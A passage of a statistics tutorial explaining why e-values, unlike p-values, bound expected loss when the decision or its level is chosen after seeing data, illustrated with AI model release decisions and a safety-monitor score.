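### Choosing the level after seeing the data

The harm from a wrong decision can also change once the results are in. *Beyond Neyman-Pearson* (Grünwald, 2022) gives the example of a vaccine trial planned to decide whether to vaccinate everyone over 60. The evidence is very strong and the virus spreads faster than expected, so officials consider vaccinating everyone over 40. An ordinary test gives no guarantee for that new decision, however small its p-value.

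Grünwald replaces the false alarm rate with the expected loss when the null is true, and requires this to be at most ℓ. An ordinary 5% test is the special case in which ℓ is 1 and a false alarm causes a loss of 20, because 5% of 20 is 1.

Suppose a developer can respond to worrying results by running more tests, delaying the release or withdrawing the model. If the system is in fact safe, these responses waste 20, 100 and 500 units. The obvious p-value rule takes the most drastic action whose cost, multiplied by the p-value, is at most 1. That means more tests at 0.05, a delay at 0.01 and withdrawal at 0.002. On safe systems the expected waste is

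(0.05 − 0.01) × 20 + (0.01 − 0.002) × 100 + 0.002 × 500 = 2.6,

well above the limit of 1. With enough additional drastic options, the expected waste can grow without bound. The developer in this example had fixed every cost in advance, so having more than two possible losses is enough to break the p-value rule.

The rule can also fail with only two actions if the data influence which action is on offer. In Grünwald's example, officials propose more drastic measures when the p-value is smaller. He calculates an expected loss of 3ℓ, but this counts a high-loss action at p-values between 0.01 and 0.02, where his rule would not select it. The correct figure is 2ℓ, which is still twice the limit.

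With an e-value E, the developer instead takes the most drastic action whose loss under the null is at most E × ℓ. An e-value of 120 would allow a delay but not a withdrawal. Under the null, E has an expected value of at most 1, so the expected loss is at most ℓ.

The guarantee requires that the e-value be valid, that the developer choose its formula before seeing the data, and that the limit ℓ not depend on the data. The available actions and the losses they carry may depend on the data in any way, even one that nobody can describe. P-values are safe in general only if the loss takes just two values and its size is independent of the data.

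E-values are also essentially the only way to get this guarantee. Grünwald proves that if a rule has the guarantee, and no other rule with the guarantee improves on it, then it takes the most drastic action that some e-value allows. In an ordinary test, this means the analyst may choose the level after seeing the e-value. An e-value of 25 justifies a rejection at 4% even if the analyst chose 4% afterward. Ramdas and Wang point out that even a p-value of 0.0001 justifies a rejection at 5% only if the analyst chose 5% beforehand.

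The guarantee is that the ratio of the false alarm rate at the chosen level to that level is at most 1 on average. It doesn't ensure that at most 1% of the safe systems tested at a chosen level of 1% are rejected. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) notes that such a conditional guarantee is generally unattainable. For example, suppose an e-value is 100 on 1% of safe systems and 0 on the rest, and the developer chooses the 1% level when it is 100 and the 5% level otherwise. Every safe system tested at the 1% level then gets a false alarm, so the ratio at that level is 100. Only 1% of safe systems are tested at that level, and the ratio is 0 for the rest, so the average is 1.

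Grünwald suggests setting ℓ to the loss from doing nothing when one should have acted. In the earlier example, the loss is 100 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm, so the developer would raise the alarm at any e-value of 0.01 or more, which is nearly always. This choice of ℓ ignores how rare danger is, so it doesn't replace the Bayesian calculation.

The guarantee also limits only the losses that occur when the null is true. An e-value against "safe" limits the expected loss from overreaction, but not the harm from missed danger. To limit that harm, the developer needs an e-value against "dangerous". If dangerous systems score at least 2 standard deviations higher on a monitor, e^(2−2z) is such an e-value, and a score of −1 gives 55. Suppose ℓ is 1, and a dangerous system would do 20 units of harm in a small pilot and 500 in a full release. The developer may run the pilot but not the full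 release. If new safeguards later reduce the possible harm of a full release to 50 units, the developer may go ahead with it using the same e-value, and the limit on expected harm still holds.
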